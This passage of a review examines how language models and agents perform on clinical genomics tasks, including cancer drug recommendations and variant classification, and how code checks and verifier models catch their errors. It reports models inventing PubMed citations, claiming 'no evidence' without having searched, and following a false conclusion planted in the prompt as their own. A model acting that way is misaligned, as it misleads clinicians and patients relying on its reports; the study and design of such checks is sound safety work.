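These raw rates are misleading. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, had the worst rate, endorsing the drug in 81.4% of the resistance cases. But it also endorsed the drug in 82.3% of the controls, so it may have endorsed almost any drug regardless of the alteration. A low rate can also be misleading, since a model that rejected every drug would score 0% but would also reject the drugs that work.

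### The matched difference

Ashrafi and Daneshjou therefore compared each model's answers on resistance cases with its answers on controls for the same gene and the same level of evidence. For each such group, they subtracted the share of resistance cases endorsed from the share of controls endorsed. They then averaged the differences, giving each group a weight equal to its number of resistance cases:

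matched difference = Σ *n* × (*S* − *R*) / Σ *n*

Here *n* is the number of resistance cases in a group, *S* is the percentage of controls the model endorsed, and *R* is the percentage of resistance cases it endorsed. Suppose one gene has six resistance cases. The model endorses two of them (33%) and 80% of the controls, a difference of 47 percentage points. If a second gene has two resistance cases and a difference of zero, the matched difference is (6 × 47 + 2 × 0) / 8, or about 35 percentage points.

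A model that always separated the two kinds of case would score 100. One that endorsed everything, or rejected everything, would score 0.

Matching by gene prevents a model from scoring well just because it recognises well-known drug targets. MedGemma 4B, a small medical model, had a difference of 23.0 when the researchers matched only the level of evidence, but 4.1 when they also matched the gene. The model could distinguish genes that tend to have drugs from those that don't, but it could barely identify which alterations in a gene make those drugs fail.

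| Model | Resistance cases endorsed | Resistance cases strongly recommended | Controls endorsed | Matched difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.7% | 4.5% | 70.1% | 39.7 |
| GPT-5 | 21.8% | 11.9% | 68.2% | 38.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.5% | 20.8% | 69.4% | 35.9 |
| o4-mini | 21.8% | 13.8% | 61.7% | 29.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.6% | 22.8% | 79.4% | 23.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 35.3% | 8.0% | 71.1% | 21.8 |
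| GPT-4o | 54.2% | 5.8% | 79.9% | 16.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72.4% | 15.4% | 86.8% | 5.3 |
| MedGemma 4B | 34.6% | 26.3% | 58.9% | 4.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81.4% | 19.2% | 82.3% | −2.1 |

The margin of error for the last three models includes zero, so the test doesn't show that they can distinguish resistance from sensitivity at all. MedGemma's raw rate looks much better than GPT-4o's, mostly because MedGemma answered "insufficient evidence" half the time.

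The rate of strong recommendations is still needed alongside the matched difference because it measures danger more directly. Suggesting that doctors consider a drug, for instance in a clinical trial, can be defensible when the evidence of resistance is weak, but a strong recommendation is much harder to defend. GPT-5 separated the two kinds of case far better than GPT-4o, but it strongly recommended a drug in 11.9% of the resistance cases, twice GPT-4o's rate.

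The models separated the two kinds of case less well as the evidence became weaker. Claude Opus 5's difference was 60 percentage points for evidence from clinical studies, 51 for case reports and 21 for laboratory work alone. Ashrafi and Daneshjou argue that the models weren't simply discounting weak evidence, because they still endorsed the controls more often when both kinds of case had only laboratory support. That shows some sensitivity to the direction of the evidence, but it doesn't rule out discounting, because a model that mostly ignored laboratory findings would also treat the two kinds of case more alike.

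### A measure chosen after the planned test

Before running any model on these cases, Ashrafi and Daneshjou had preregistered a different analysis, which compared resistant and sensitive alterations for the same gene and drug in a half of the data that they had set aside. They originally planned to compare how often models endorsed the drug. After analysing the other half, but before touching the half they had set aside, they changed the main question to whether models strongly recommended the drug less often when the alteration causes resistance. The estimate pointed that way for eight of nine models but was statistically significant for only three. The researchers call this result null to weak.

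Six models have a clearly positive matched difference on the full data, but only Claude Opus 5, o4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 still do on the half that the researchers had set aside. That half has only 14 genes, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. The result therefore doesn't prove that the six models without a clearly positive difference there can't tell resistance from sensitivity. The researchers defined the matched difference only after seeing it in the data, and they call every finding that uses it exploratory.

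The gap between the top and bottom of the table is convincing, but the exact order isn't. When the researchers repeated the test with four of the models and let their answers vary, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed places with both GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. The table also shows more about the models' ages than about their makers. OpenAI's older models are near the bottom, while GPT-5 is level with Claude Opus 5, which already has a successor.

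### Stating the resistance and recommending the drug

In a separate prompt, Ashrafi and Daneshjou asked seven of the models whether the alteration in each resistance case causes resistance to the drug. The models answered yes in 63.5% to 88.5% of cases. The researchers then looked at what each model had recommended in those cases.

| Model | Cases where it stated resistance | Share of those where it endorsed the drug |
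|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 198 | 9.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 233 | 9.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 253 | 23.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 239 | 32.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 209 | 42.6% |
| GPT-4o | 228 | 60.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 276 | 78.3% |

GPT-4o-mini stated the resistance more often than any other model and also endorsed the drug most often. It endorsed a drug 78.3% of the time after stating resistance, compared with 20.7% after a "don't know" answer. GPT-4o showed the same pattern.

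A tendency to agree with whatever is asked could explain this more simply than a failure to use knowledge. The models were asked the resistance question only about resistance cases, for which the correct answer was always yes. A model that tends to agree would confirm the resistance and endorse the drug without knowing anything about either. GPT-4o-mini may be such a model, since it also endorsed 86.8% of the controls. Asking the resistance question about the controls would help distinguish the two explanations.

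The published rates also show that strong and weak models fail in different ways. Claude Opus 5 endorsed the drug in 74 resistance cases, but it had stated the resistance in only about 23 of them. In the rest, it had answered that it didn't know or that there was no resistance, and better retrieval could prevent many of those errors. GPT-4o-mini endorsed the drug in 226 resistance cases and had stated the resistance in about 216, so more facts alone would be less likely to help.

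### Conclusions that the model never reached

If a model can identify the resistance but doesn't use it when answering the treatment question, reminding it of its earlier answer should help. Ashrafi and Daneshjou repeated the treatment question and included that answer, presented as the model's own conclusion. When the answer was "yes, confers resistance", endorsement of the treatment fell to between 0.0% and 3.5% for all seven models.

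In the same cases, where each model had stated the resistance, the researchers then wrote in the prompt that it had concluded there was none. GPT-4o's endorsement rate rose from 60.5% without any reminder to 95.2%. GPT-4.1 went from 32.6% to 84.5% and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 42.6% to 77.0%. Claude Opus 5 and o4-mini changed much less, to 17.6% and 16.7%, and the change for Claude Opus 5 is within the margin of error.

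One false sentence about GPT-4.1's own earlier conclusion also raised the share of these cases in which it strongly recommended the drug from 6.3% to 55.6%.

The prompt also asked the models to base their judgement on the evidence for the specific alteration. That instruction alone changed endorsement by less than one percentage point on average, while the quoted conclusion alone lowered it by 35 points. The models followed the conclusion in the prompt, whether or not it was theirs. Ashrafi and Daneshjou attributed the conclusion only to the model itself, so the test doesn't show whether the models would defer as readily to one from a colleague or a database.

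Agents work in steps and carry earlier conclusions forward as text, so a later step can repeat an earlier mistake. Suppose an agent correctly reads a paper that reports resistance, but a later step summarises it as "no resistance found". The final step may rely on that summary, even if the model would have answered correctly without it. The agent's record would still contain the right paper and extract.

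### When the evidence is in the prompt

Ashrafi and Daneshjou also tested models with the decisive evidence in the prompt. They added CIViC's own statement about the case, presented as a search result, and changed nothing else. Strong recommendations in resistance cases fell from as much as 22.8% to between 0.3% and 3.5%. Most of the seven models also endorsed more of the drugs that do work, so those models hadn't simply become more cautious.

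The prompt included the statement that the answer key was based on, so the test sets an upper limit on what perfect retrieval could achieve with these models. Even with this contrary evidence in the prompt, the models endorsed the drug in 6.1% to 23.1% of the resistance cases, mostly by suggesting that doctors consider it. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at about 72 of 312 cases.

A control experiment tested whether the models responded to the statement's content or merely to the presence of extra text. It replaced the statement with one about a different alteration in the same gene, which makes tumours sensitive to a drug. GPT-4o's endorsement fell from 54.2% to 17.6% with the relevant statement but only to 44.6% with the irrelevant one, so it had evidently used the content.

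Claude Haiku 4.5 endorsed the drug more often after it was given a statement about the wrong alteration (52.6%, up from 44.6%), so misattributed evidence swayed its recommendations. Gemini 2.5 Flash endorsed the drug much less often with either statement, falling from 29.5% to 4.5% with the irrelevant one and 6.1% with the relevant one. A lower error rate after retrieval therefore doesn't show that Gemini used the evidence.

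### How the database changes the result

All these rates depend on CIViC being correct. When Ashrafi and Daneshjou ran three OpenAI models on the other four databases, the share of resistance cases in which the models endorsed the drug changed greatly.

| Database | Resistance cases | Laboratory evidence only | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIViC | 312 | 45.8% | 35.3% | 54.2% | 72.4% |
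| JAX Clinical Knowledgebase | 998 | 87.2% | 33.1% | 50.3% | 69.5% |
| Cancer Genome Interpreter | 113 | 21.2% | 8.8% | 33.6% | 43.4% |
| Molecular Oncology Almanac | 20 | 40.0% | 15.0% | 35.0% | 45.0% |
| OncoKB | 21 | 76.2% | 4.8% | 38.1% | 61.9% |

GPT-4.1 appears to make dangerous errors seven times as often on CIViC as on OncoKB, although OncoKB contributed only 21 cases. The pattern extends beyond OpenAI's older models. Claude Opus 5 endorsed the drug in 23.7% of CIViC's resistance cases and 6.2% of those from the Cancer Genome Interpreter. The databases cover mostly different cases and include different amounts of weak evidence, so each rate describes a model's performance on one database rather than how often it errs in general.

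The databases also differ on individual cases. OncoKB had an assessment for 175 of CIViC's 312 resistance cases but listed resistance to the same drug in only 41. The other 134 CIViC entries aren't necessarily wrong, since OncoKB may require stronger evidence.

On the 41 cases that both databases list as resistant, the best models made almost no errors. o4-mini never endorsed the drug, while GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each endorsed it in one case (2.4%). The weaker models did not improve in the same way. Qwen 2.5 7B endorsed the drug in 95.1% of cases, and Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly recommended it in 39.0%, a higher rate than in the full set. With 41 cases from eight genes, these percentages are imprecise, but the gap between the best and worst models is too wide to dismiss.

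All but one of Claude Opus 5's 74 endorsements came in cases that OncoKB did not confirm. Some may have reflected sensible doubts about a weak entry. Others may have been errors about rare alterations, because confirmed resistance is usually also the best known. No clinician has judged the cases, so it is not yet known how many belong in each group or how often a doctor would have given the same answer. The prompts also left out earlier treatments, which a tumour board would want to know.

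### Testing the step from evidence to conclusion

Suppose an agent writes in a report that ABL1 T315I causes resistance to imatinib, cites a suitable paper, and then lists imatinib as a treatment option. Checking that the paper exists and supports the resistance claim would not reveal the error, nor would measuring how much of the relevant literature the agent found. Catching it requires comparing the recommendation with the evidence in the same report.

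A laboratory can test this step separately by giving the agent a fixed set of correct evidence and marking only the conclusion. If the agent fails, better searching won't solve the problem. The test cases should include alterations in the same gene with opposite effects, because it was impossible to tell from Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to the resistance cases alone whether it was reading the alteration or agreeing with everything. The laboratory can also replace one piece of evidence with its opposite and check whether the agent changes its conclusion, as it should if it uses the evidence.

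The laboratory could test a multi-step agent by inserting a false intermediate conclusion and checking whether the final report follows it or returns to the source. Ashrafi and Daneshjou ran a similar test, but they used single prompts without tools. An agent that can reopen the paper might do better, but it might not reopen it.

Running a model once on each test case doesn't show whether its answers are stable. Ashrafi and Daneshjou ran GPT-4o three times on the same resistance cases, with its answers free to vary, and in almost a quarter of them it endorsed the drug in some runs but not others. Its overall endorsement rate stayed between 51.9% and 52.9%, so that rate didn't reflect how unstable the answers for individual patients were.

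## Which errors can fixed code catch?

If a report lists a drug that the tumour resists according to the report's own evidence, a simple program can catch the contradiction, provided that the drug, the variant and the evidence are in separate fields. A deterministic check like this gives the same result every time for the same input, and fluent writing can't influence it. A laboratory could run six such checks on every draft, in this order:

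| Check | Input | Test | If the test fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The draft's variant name and the patient's variant file | The name, genome build and transcript lead to the patient's coordinate and base change | Stop the report |
| Citations | Every paper and database identifier | It exists, its title matches, and a tool returned it during this run | Remove the claim |
| Quotations | Quoted sentences and numbers, and stored copies of the sources | Each one appears in the source | Return the claim to the agent |
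| Missing data | The status of every database query | The query worked and the database covers the position | Record "no data" and award no points |
| Classification | The accepted criteria and their strengths | The points add up to a class, and no source counts twice | Send the criteria to a specialist |
| Conclusion | The drafted class and treatments | They agree with the computed class and the accepted evidence | Hold the report |

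Each check relies on the earlier ones. If the variant's name is wrong, even an exact quotation from a real paper is evidence about the wrong variant. The checks also need the agent's written output to be structured. ClinGen's *ACMGv4 Variant Pathogenicity Profile*, a draft data format, would record each piece of evidence, its score, and the person or program that contributed it.

### The variant's identity

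Freeman, Hart and colleagues (2017) explain that the HGVS rules for naming variants are so complex that published names are often wrong. Their program, *VariantValidator*, checks names against the rules and converts them between formats. *Mutalyzer 2* describes a similar checker and notes that two genetics journals require authors to use such a tool.

A valid name can still belong to the wrong variant, so the code must also convert the draft's name into a coordinate and compare that coordinate with the patient's file. Checking the reference base can reveal a wrong genome build, but there are only four bases, so a wrong position will have the expected one about a quarter of the time. It's safer to read the build from the patient's file. Someone at the laboratory has to choose a transcript for the gene, but code can then confirm that the draft uses it.

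### Citations and quotations

Checking that a cited paper exists catches few false citations. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026) gave three models without search tools 36 scenarios about rare nerve and muscle diseases and told them to cite a PubMed number for every claim. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 577 different numbers, of which 34 matched no paper, 455 belonged to papers in unrelated fields, and 88 belonged to papers on neuromuscular disease. Across the three models, an existence check would have caught 80 of the 1,001 wrong numbers, or 8%. Most numbers in PubMed's range belong to some paper, so an invented number usually does too.

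Comparing the paper's title with the title in the draft would catch many more. Accepting only identifiers that a tool returned during the same run would have caught all 1,001, because the models never searched.

Even a relevant paper may not support the claim. Ahmed and colleagues' own system gives the model facts already tagged with PubMed IDs, and every ID it cited was real and pointed to a paper in the right field. But GPT-4.1 compared 200 of the system's claims with the cited abstracts and rated only 53% of the abstracts as directly supporting the claim. It rated two as contradicting the claim and the rest as on topic but not establishing it.

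A stricter method requires a word-for-word quotation with every claim, and code searches for that quotation in the stored source. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 14 models with 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes guidelines. The code accepted exact matches, matches that differed only in formatting, and quotations with an ellipsis in the middle. A language model then judged whether the quotations supported every part of the claim. The table shows five of the models.

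| Model | Claims with a verified quotation | Claims fully supported by their quotations |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% |
| gpt-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| gemini-3.8-flash | 100.0% | 73.5% |
| claude-opus-5 | 98.0% | 37.1% |
| claude-haiku-4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% |

The figure for claude-opus-5 is low because the model usually quoted too little, and it doesn't mean that most of its claims were false. Nearly all its quotations supported part of the claim, and when the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1%.

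A quote from a genetics paper could leave out the variant's name. The sentence "the mutant protein retained 8% of normal activity" may appear word for word in the paper but describe a neighbouring variant. An ellipsis is riskier still, because it can remove the words that would reveal the mistake. Code could require the quoted passage to include one of the variant's names, much as AcmGENTIC makes no decision on a paper that it can't match to the variant. But this would exclude good evidence from tables and figures, where the name and the result are often far apart.

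Numbers need a different test because a value such as 0.03 can occur many times in one paper. For database results, the program can copy the value from the correct field into the report, so the model never has to generate it.

### Missing data and fixed queries

Code should label each empty search result with the reason it is empty. For an empty gnomAD result, it should enter "no data" unless it can confirm that the query succeeded and used the right genome build, and that gnomAD covers the position well. A "no data" entry adds no points toward a pathogenic or benign classification.

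A test of CIViC MCP, which connects language models to the CIViC cancer database, shows why the label matters. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues treated "no evidence" and "does not support" as separate answers. Without the tool, GPT-5 answered "no evidence" for 65 of the 108 cases in which CIViC held supporting evidence. A reader could easily mistake that answer for the result of a database search, although the model had never searched CIViC.

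The developers first let the model write its own database queries. Claude Sonnet 4 often got the types and arguments wrong, even though it could read the database's schema, and its queries failed or returned too much data. The developers then wrote two fixed queries, one for single studies and one for summaries, and the model now fills in only the variant, cancer and drug. GPT-5 reached 95% accuracy this way, compared with 83% in Agent Mode, where it browsed the website like a human user and took about ten times as long.

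Fixed code can also introduce errors. CIViC MCP converts each name to the most similar one on a list by counting shared pairs of neighbouring characters. The similarity score is twice the number of shared pairs divided by the total number of pairs in both names. "EZH2 Y646F" and "EZH2 Y646N" are different variants, but they share eight of their nine pairs, so their score is 16/18, or 0.89. If one were missing from the list, the program could pick the other, and the paper describes no minimum score that would prevent this. For variants, accepting only exact names and aliases that curators have confirmed would be safer.

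### Recomputing the class

Code is well suited to adding up the points for the criteria a variant meets. GPT-4o classified most of the likely pathogenic variants in ACL VariantBench as uncertain, even though it had identified the criteria they met. A short program would have classified them correctly from the same criteria.

The program still needs the right rules. Mayo Clinic's slides set the threshold for "benign" at −6 points, the table of cut-offs used in the study of infertile men sets it at −7, and the draft of the new guideline sets it at −4. A variant with −6 points is benign or likely benign depending on the version, so the report should name the version used. ELLA's *Adapt to ACMG Sequence Variant Classification (SVC) 4.0*, a planning note for one such rule engine, lists new evidence codes and detailed decision trees among the changes, which means that changing versions takes more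 than new numbers.

Rule engines have bugs, too. A week after the latest pilot phase launched, ClinGen fixed an error in its draft calculator, which had added up some values before capping them at the permitted maximum. A bug like this affects every variant the rule applies to, but developers can find it with test cases and fix it for all of them at once.

A more basic problem is that code can apply the rules correctly to wrong evidence. *Six agents and one boring rule engine* (2026), a developer's blog post, describes a system in which language models collect the evidence and about 200 lines of code choose the class. In its example, the system counts a ClinVar record as PS1, and the code combines this with PM2 and PP3 to get "likely pathogenic". At the 2015 strengths, these criteria total 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 points, so the class is correct for them. But PS1 requires a *different* DNA change that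 causes the same amino acid change, and the example mentions only a record with a pathogenic classification. If the record is for the patient's own variant, it qualifies for at most PP5, a supporting criterion for classifications from a reputable source. The total would then be at most 4 points, which makes the variant one of uncertain significance.

The post also wrongly states that "likely pathogenic" always requires a strong criterion, when three moderate ones are enough. A developer with the same misconception could easily build it into the code.

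In the invented case of the woman with a family history of ovarian cancer, the checks would catch a laboratory study that doesn't exist. They might catch a study of a neighbouring variant if the quotation had to include the variant's name. But if the agent graded a crude experiment on the right variant as strong evidence, the checks would accept it, because the paper and the quotation are real and the total is 7 points, as the draft claims.

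Code can stop an agent from using the same paper or prediction under two criteria. Avoiding such double counting is one of the new guideline's goals (Laner, 2026). Code has much more difficulty detecting that two papers describe the same patient.

People who use the same calculator also choose different inputs. In Biesecker and colleagues' pilot, all the curators worked from the same evidence. The organisers expected one deletion to be classified as likely pathogenic, but only 16 of the 26 classifications agreed, and the other 10 were "uncertain". For another variant, all 26 were "likely benign" because of a single point from prediction programs, but 42% of the curators disagreed with their own result. Recomputing a class therefore confirms only that it follows from the rules and the chosen criteria.

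### ARGUS: code interprets the evidence

Some systems use code to make the judgements from the start, so there is less to check at the end. Dutta and colleagues redesigned ARGUS this way after a language model reported a gain in binding where there was no binding. The model may now choose which database to search and may write the report, but only code may interpret the evidence.

ARGUS holds 458 prediction models, each for one transcription factor. It selects the factors relevant to the variant and the tissue, and each model reads 510 bases of DNA around the variant, once with the reference base and once with the changed one. Code then labels the two binding probabilities:

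- **Gain or loss of binding:** one probability is at least 0.5 and the other is below it.
- **Strengthened or weakened binding:** both are at least 0.5 but differ.
- **Retained binding:** both are at least 0.5 and almost equal.
- **No confident binding:** both are below 0.5.

The prototype's scores of 0.007 and 0.0009 would get the last label, regardless of their ratio. If both probabilities are above 0.95, the code adds a warning that the model has reached the top of its range.

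Each prediction then becomes a hypothesis to test. A planner chooses a source, a tool queries it, and a verifier interprets the result and updates the record. The planner then looks at the updated record and either chooses another source or stops. By default, it is a fixed program that tries three sources in order:

1. ADASTRA, a database of laboratory experiments that compare how strongly a factor binds to each base.
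2. JASPAR, a catalogue of the DNA patterns that factors prefer.
3. ENCODE's map of regulatory elements, the stretches of DNA that control genes.

The verifier is also fixed code, and it has ten possible outcomes for an ADASTRA result. If there is a significant difference between the two bases, the hypothesis becomes "supported" when the direction matches the prediction and "contradicted" when it doesn't. If the prediction model had reached the top of its range and shown no difference, the hypothesis becomes "rescued", because the experiments show an effect the model probably missed.

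A non-significant result counts against a predicted difference only if there were enough data to detect one; otherwise, the hypothesis stays open. If the model predicted no difference, a non-significant result is neutral. If a factor has no data for the variant, or a query to ENCODE's map fails, the code records the evidence as unavailable.

JASPAR and ENCODE provide only indirect evidence, so they can never lead to any of those three verdicts. When no source is left, a stopping rule assigns "partially supported" if the indirect support is consistent and "abstained" if the evidence is mixed, weak or missing.

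The language model then writes the report from these labelled facts. One of them is a flag called CAN_CLAIM_EXPERIMENTAL, which is true only if direct experiments support the hypothesis. When the flag is false, the instructions forbid the model from claiming experimental confirmation.

Dutta and colleagues tried ARGUS on rs6983267, the variant from the prototype's error. Two of the four factors they tested show how the search depends on what it finds:

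| | FOXA1 | KLF6 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted binding with the reference and the changed base | 0.995 and 0.995 | 0.596 and 0.915 |
| Label | Retained, top of range | Strengthened |
| ADASTRA | Significantly more binding to the reference base in 15 experiments | No data for this variant |
| JASPAR | Not needed | Match falls from 0.725 to 0.577, which contradicts the prediction |
| ENCODE | Not needed | Variant lies in a probable enhancer, which counts as support |
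| Steps | 3 | 8 |
| Verdict | Rescued | Abstained |

ARGUS abstained on the KLF6 prediction because no experiment had tested it and the DNA pattern was evidence against it. The prediction would have sounded plausible, since the variant appears to strengthen binding in a region that probably controls a gene.

Some of the labels are unconvincing. The same enhancer counted as support for KLF6 but as background for two other factors, RAD21 and SP1, although it provides no specific evidence about any of them. The KLF6 label didn't change the verdict, since the stopping rule still gave "abstained" when Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced the fixed planner and skipped the enhancer search for KLF6.

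In each of three repeats, Claude reached the same verdicts as the fixed planner on five hypotheses, including one at a second variant, with 9 tool calls instead of 13. Claude cost about one cent more per hypothesis. Both planners used the same verifier and sources, so their verdicts were unlikely to differ much, but Claude did identify which search could not settle the question.

Five hypotheses are far too few to measure accuracy, and ARGUS abstained on four of them. The researchers had no independent reference answers, so it isn't clear whether another system could have drawn a sound conclusion in those four cases. They also didn't evaluate the written reports. The flag is an instruction that the model could fail to follow, so a further check should search the finished text for claims of experimental support.

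### OtoVCE: a model inside a rule engine

*OtoVCE* (Ye, Wang and Chen, 2026) tested a similar division of work on thousands of variants. The system classifies missense variants in genes linked to inherited hearing loss. It first collects population frequencies, prediction scores and other database records. A rule engine that uses no language model then applies 17 rules, most of them from ClinGen's expert panel for hearing loss.

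If the result is uncertain, OtoVCE checks whether the variant is on a hand-made list of laboratory experiments. If so, code assigns the strength from that list. Otherwise, it searches five sources for papers and gives them to DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 model, along with ClinGen's advice on grading experiments. The model returns strengths for PS3, BS3 and PS4 (the variant is much more common in patients than in healthy people), with a PubMed ID for each source. Code removes IDs that don't exist and combines the strengths with the other evidence using the formula behind the point system.

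The model therefore never chooses the class. It also isn't given variants whose probability of being pathogenic is already at least 99% or at most 10%. The lower limit is questionable because the formula starts at 10%, so a variant with no evidence in either direction would skip the literature search, even though a paper might settle its classification.

Ye and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the chance that a random pathogenic variant scores higher than a random benign one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They also measured how many pathogenic variants OtoVCE found at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of benign variants.

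| Test set | Variants | AUC | Pathogenic variants found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClinVar records from after 1 January 2024 | 1,885 | 0.997 | 93.6% |
| OTOF, a gene left out of training | 205 | 0.993 | 66.4% |
| Deafness Variation Database | 2,835 | 0.917 | 34.3% |
| Training variants, without the rules based on the trained predictor | 8,096 | 0.976 | 72.5% |

OtoVCE performed very well on recent ClinVar records, where REVEL, a widely used prediction program, found 66.5% of the pathogenic variants. But OtoVCE did much worse on the Deafness Variation Database, even though it also uses that database as a source of evidence.

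The language model contributed little to these scores. On the training variants, the rule engine alone had an AUC of 0.965, and adding the model raised it to 0.976. The share of pathogenic variants found rose by 5.5 percentage points. Ye and colleagues call this gain modest and argue that the main benefit is that the output is a graded criterion with a citation a curator can look up.

The model also needed a prediction of how each variant damages the protein, for example by destroying its function. A separate predictor, trained on hearing-loss variants, supplied this. Without the prediction in the prompt, DeepSeek-V3's evidence strengths had an AUC of 0.537, close to chance. With the prediction and the same papers, the AUC was 0.715.

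The hint may have helped the model find the right passages, but it may also have biased the model toward a particular answer. If so, the evidence from the literature would partly repeat the predictor's output, which the rule engine already counts elsewhere. Code can't detect this double counting from the citations.

All 3,185 PubMed IDs that the model cited existed, as expected, since it had been given the papers. But checking that a citation exists would not catch a model that cites a real paper and grades its experiment too generously because of a pathogenic classification memorized in training. Such classifications could therefore still influence the result, although Ye and colleagues argue that requiring graded evidence with a real citation keeps them out.

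The researchers compared OtoVCE's classifications of 50 variants with those of ClinGen's panel. Agreement beyond chance was moderate, with a kappa of 0.57, where 1 is perfect. Both gave a definite class to 27 of the variants and agreed on whether each was pathogenic or benign.

OtoVCE did make serious errors elsewhere, calling three variants pathogenic that are benign according to ClinVar. Every available prediction program scored all three at or near its maximum, and the rules classified them as pathogenic based on that agreement. Ye and colleagues propose requiring at least one piece of evidence from another source in protein regions where the programs tend to agree. Code can easily enforce such an abstention rule, but developers first have to recognise the pattern.

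Illumina's *New in Emedgene V100.39.0 (October 16th, 2025)* (2025) describes a related safeguard already in commercial software, an automatic classifier that shows an alert when a variant requires manual curation.

### Scores that hide unsupported claims

Ghasemnejad, Argha and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents for Evidence Based Genetic Disease Severity Classification*, used fixed rules to decide how severe a symptom is. Severity ratings help laboratories choose which genes to screen in couples who plan to have children. GPT-4o reads PubMed abstracts, assigns the symptom to a category and judges whether it affects quality of life. Code then assigns one of four severity tiers. For example, cleft lip and thick eyebrows are both in the category of unusual physical features, but a cleft affects feeding and speech, so the code puts it in the more severe of the two possible tiers.

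The agent chose the right category for 90.4% of 898 expert-labelled symptoms, compared with 73.2% for GPT-4o without the abstracts. The fixed rules can't correct a wrong category, but they always give the same tier for the same answers.

The agent must cite a source for every claim. Code extracts each sentence that ends in a citation tag, and a second call to GPT-4o scores how well the source supports it, from 0 for no support to 1 for a direct statement. If the average score for a symptom is below 0.5, the code flags that symptom for review. It flagged 1,169 of 10,652 symptoms, or 11.0%.

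Two details of these rules let errors through. A sentence without a citation tag never reaches the second model, so the check can miss claims that have no source. The code also averages the scores, so four well-supported claims and one unsupported claim give 0.8, which passes. Between 5.7% and 14.1% of the claims were unsupported, depending on the severity tier. Flagging every uncited sentence and every unsupported claim would be safer for a clinical report, because one false claim can change the conclusion.

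### Evidence that no rule foresaw

The main objection to leaving decisions to code is that developers can't anticipate every kind of evidence. *Comprehensive evaluation of ACMG/AMP-based variant classification tools* (Ghasemnejad, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compares four rule engines that don't use language models. The paper lists only 17 of the 28 ACMG/AMP criteria for one of them, InterVar. Three of the four, including InterVar, don't cover PS3 or BS3, the criteria for laboratory experiments, so they can't count that evidence. On 151 patients with inherited diseases, the best of the four, Franklin, placed the responsible gene among its top ten in 61.6% of cases. LIRICAL, a program that focuses on the patient's symptoms, did so in 68.2%.

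A flexible agent can follow a lead that a rule engine would miss. For example, Zheng and colleagues' agent ClinGeX discovered that a family cited as evidence for a variant in LRP6 carried a different variant, and AVA wrote a script to check four doubtful reads. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed queries are also inflexible, and plan to let models write queries within limits so that users can ask questions the developers didn't foresee.

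However, an agent can search freely without also deciding how much its findings count. In ARGUS, Claude chose the searches while fixed code interpreted the results. A laboratory could let an agent search anywhere but require it to submit each finding with a source, a quotation and a proposed criterion. Findings that pass the checks would go to the rule engine, while those that fit no criterion would go to a specialist and add no points.

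This would have worked well for LRP6, where the discovery was a reason to withdraw evidence. Code could have held the report until someone had read the family study. However, more variants would remain uncertain while they wait for a specialist, including some that the agent had judged correctly.

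## Can a second model check the first?

Code can confirm that a quoted sentence appears in a paper, but it can't determine whether the sentence supports the claim. Suppose a draft states that a variant destroys a protein's function and correctly quotes a paper in which the altered protein was "less active" than normal. That could mean 60% of normal activity, which may be enough to keep a person healthy. Checking the claim requires reading and interpreting the paper's results, and many developers use a second call to a language model to do this.

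### How a model verifier works

A verifier tests each claim in a draft against evidence before the system accepts it. When the verifier is a language model, the process usually has four steps:

1. Split the draft into single claims. "The variant is absent from gnomAD and stops the protein working" contains two.
2. Fetch evidence for each claim from a database or the cited paper.
3. Label the claim supported, contradicted or unresolved.
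4. Correct or remove the claims that failed, and check the new version.

The verifier should read the source rather than the first model's summary of it. Ashrafi and Daneshjou found that models often follow a conclusion that the prompt presents as their own. The verifier also needs outside evidence. The NIH (2025), whose scientists built the GeneAgent system, warns that models tend to check their results against their own data, which makes them sound more confident even when they are wrong.

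### GeneAgent: checking claims against databases

GeneAgent takes a set of genes that seem to work together, gives it a name such as "limb morphogenesis", and explains what the genes do. It doesn't classify patients' variants, so its results are only indirect evidence about clinical reports.

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *GeneAgent*, used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023 both to write the descriptions and to check them. The model drafts a name and an explanation, then turns the name into claims, for example that certain genes take part in a certain signalling pathway. For each claim, the verifier extracts the gene symbols and uses them to query four web services, which cover 18 databases in total:

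- g:Profiler (eight databases) and Enrichr (four) find known processes and pathways that are unusually common among the genes.
- E-utilities searches NCBI's Gene database and PubMed.
- AgentAPI, which the researchers built, covers four databases on diseases, protein domains, protein interactions and protein complexes.

The model reads the results and labels the claim supported, partially supported or refuted. GeneAgent revises the draft based on these labels, then checks each claim in the explanation and rechecks the name before writing the final version.

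The researchers tested GeneAgent on 1,106 gene sets, each with 3 to 456 genes, and blocked databases that would have revealed the reference names. The verifier checked 15,848 claims and labelled 84% supported, 1% partially supported and 8% refuted. It gave no clear decision on the other 7%. At least one claim lacked full support in 794 gene sets, and GeneAgent changed its text for 703 of those sets.

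Two experts reviewed the verifier's decisions on 132 claims from ten randomly chosen gene sets and judged 122 of the decisions (92%) correct. However, they compared each decision with the evidence the verifier retrieved, so an accurate reading of an unsuitable record would have counted as correct. The 92% also doesn't separate missed errors from false alarms, so it doesn't show what share of false claims the verifier caught.

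Among the worst results, Wang and colleagues found that the verifier had rejected accurate names because the databases held too little about them, and had accepted wrong names after querying an unsuitable database. The first error would be a particular problem with rare variants, because databases often hold nothing about them.

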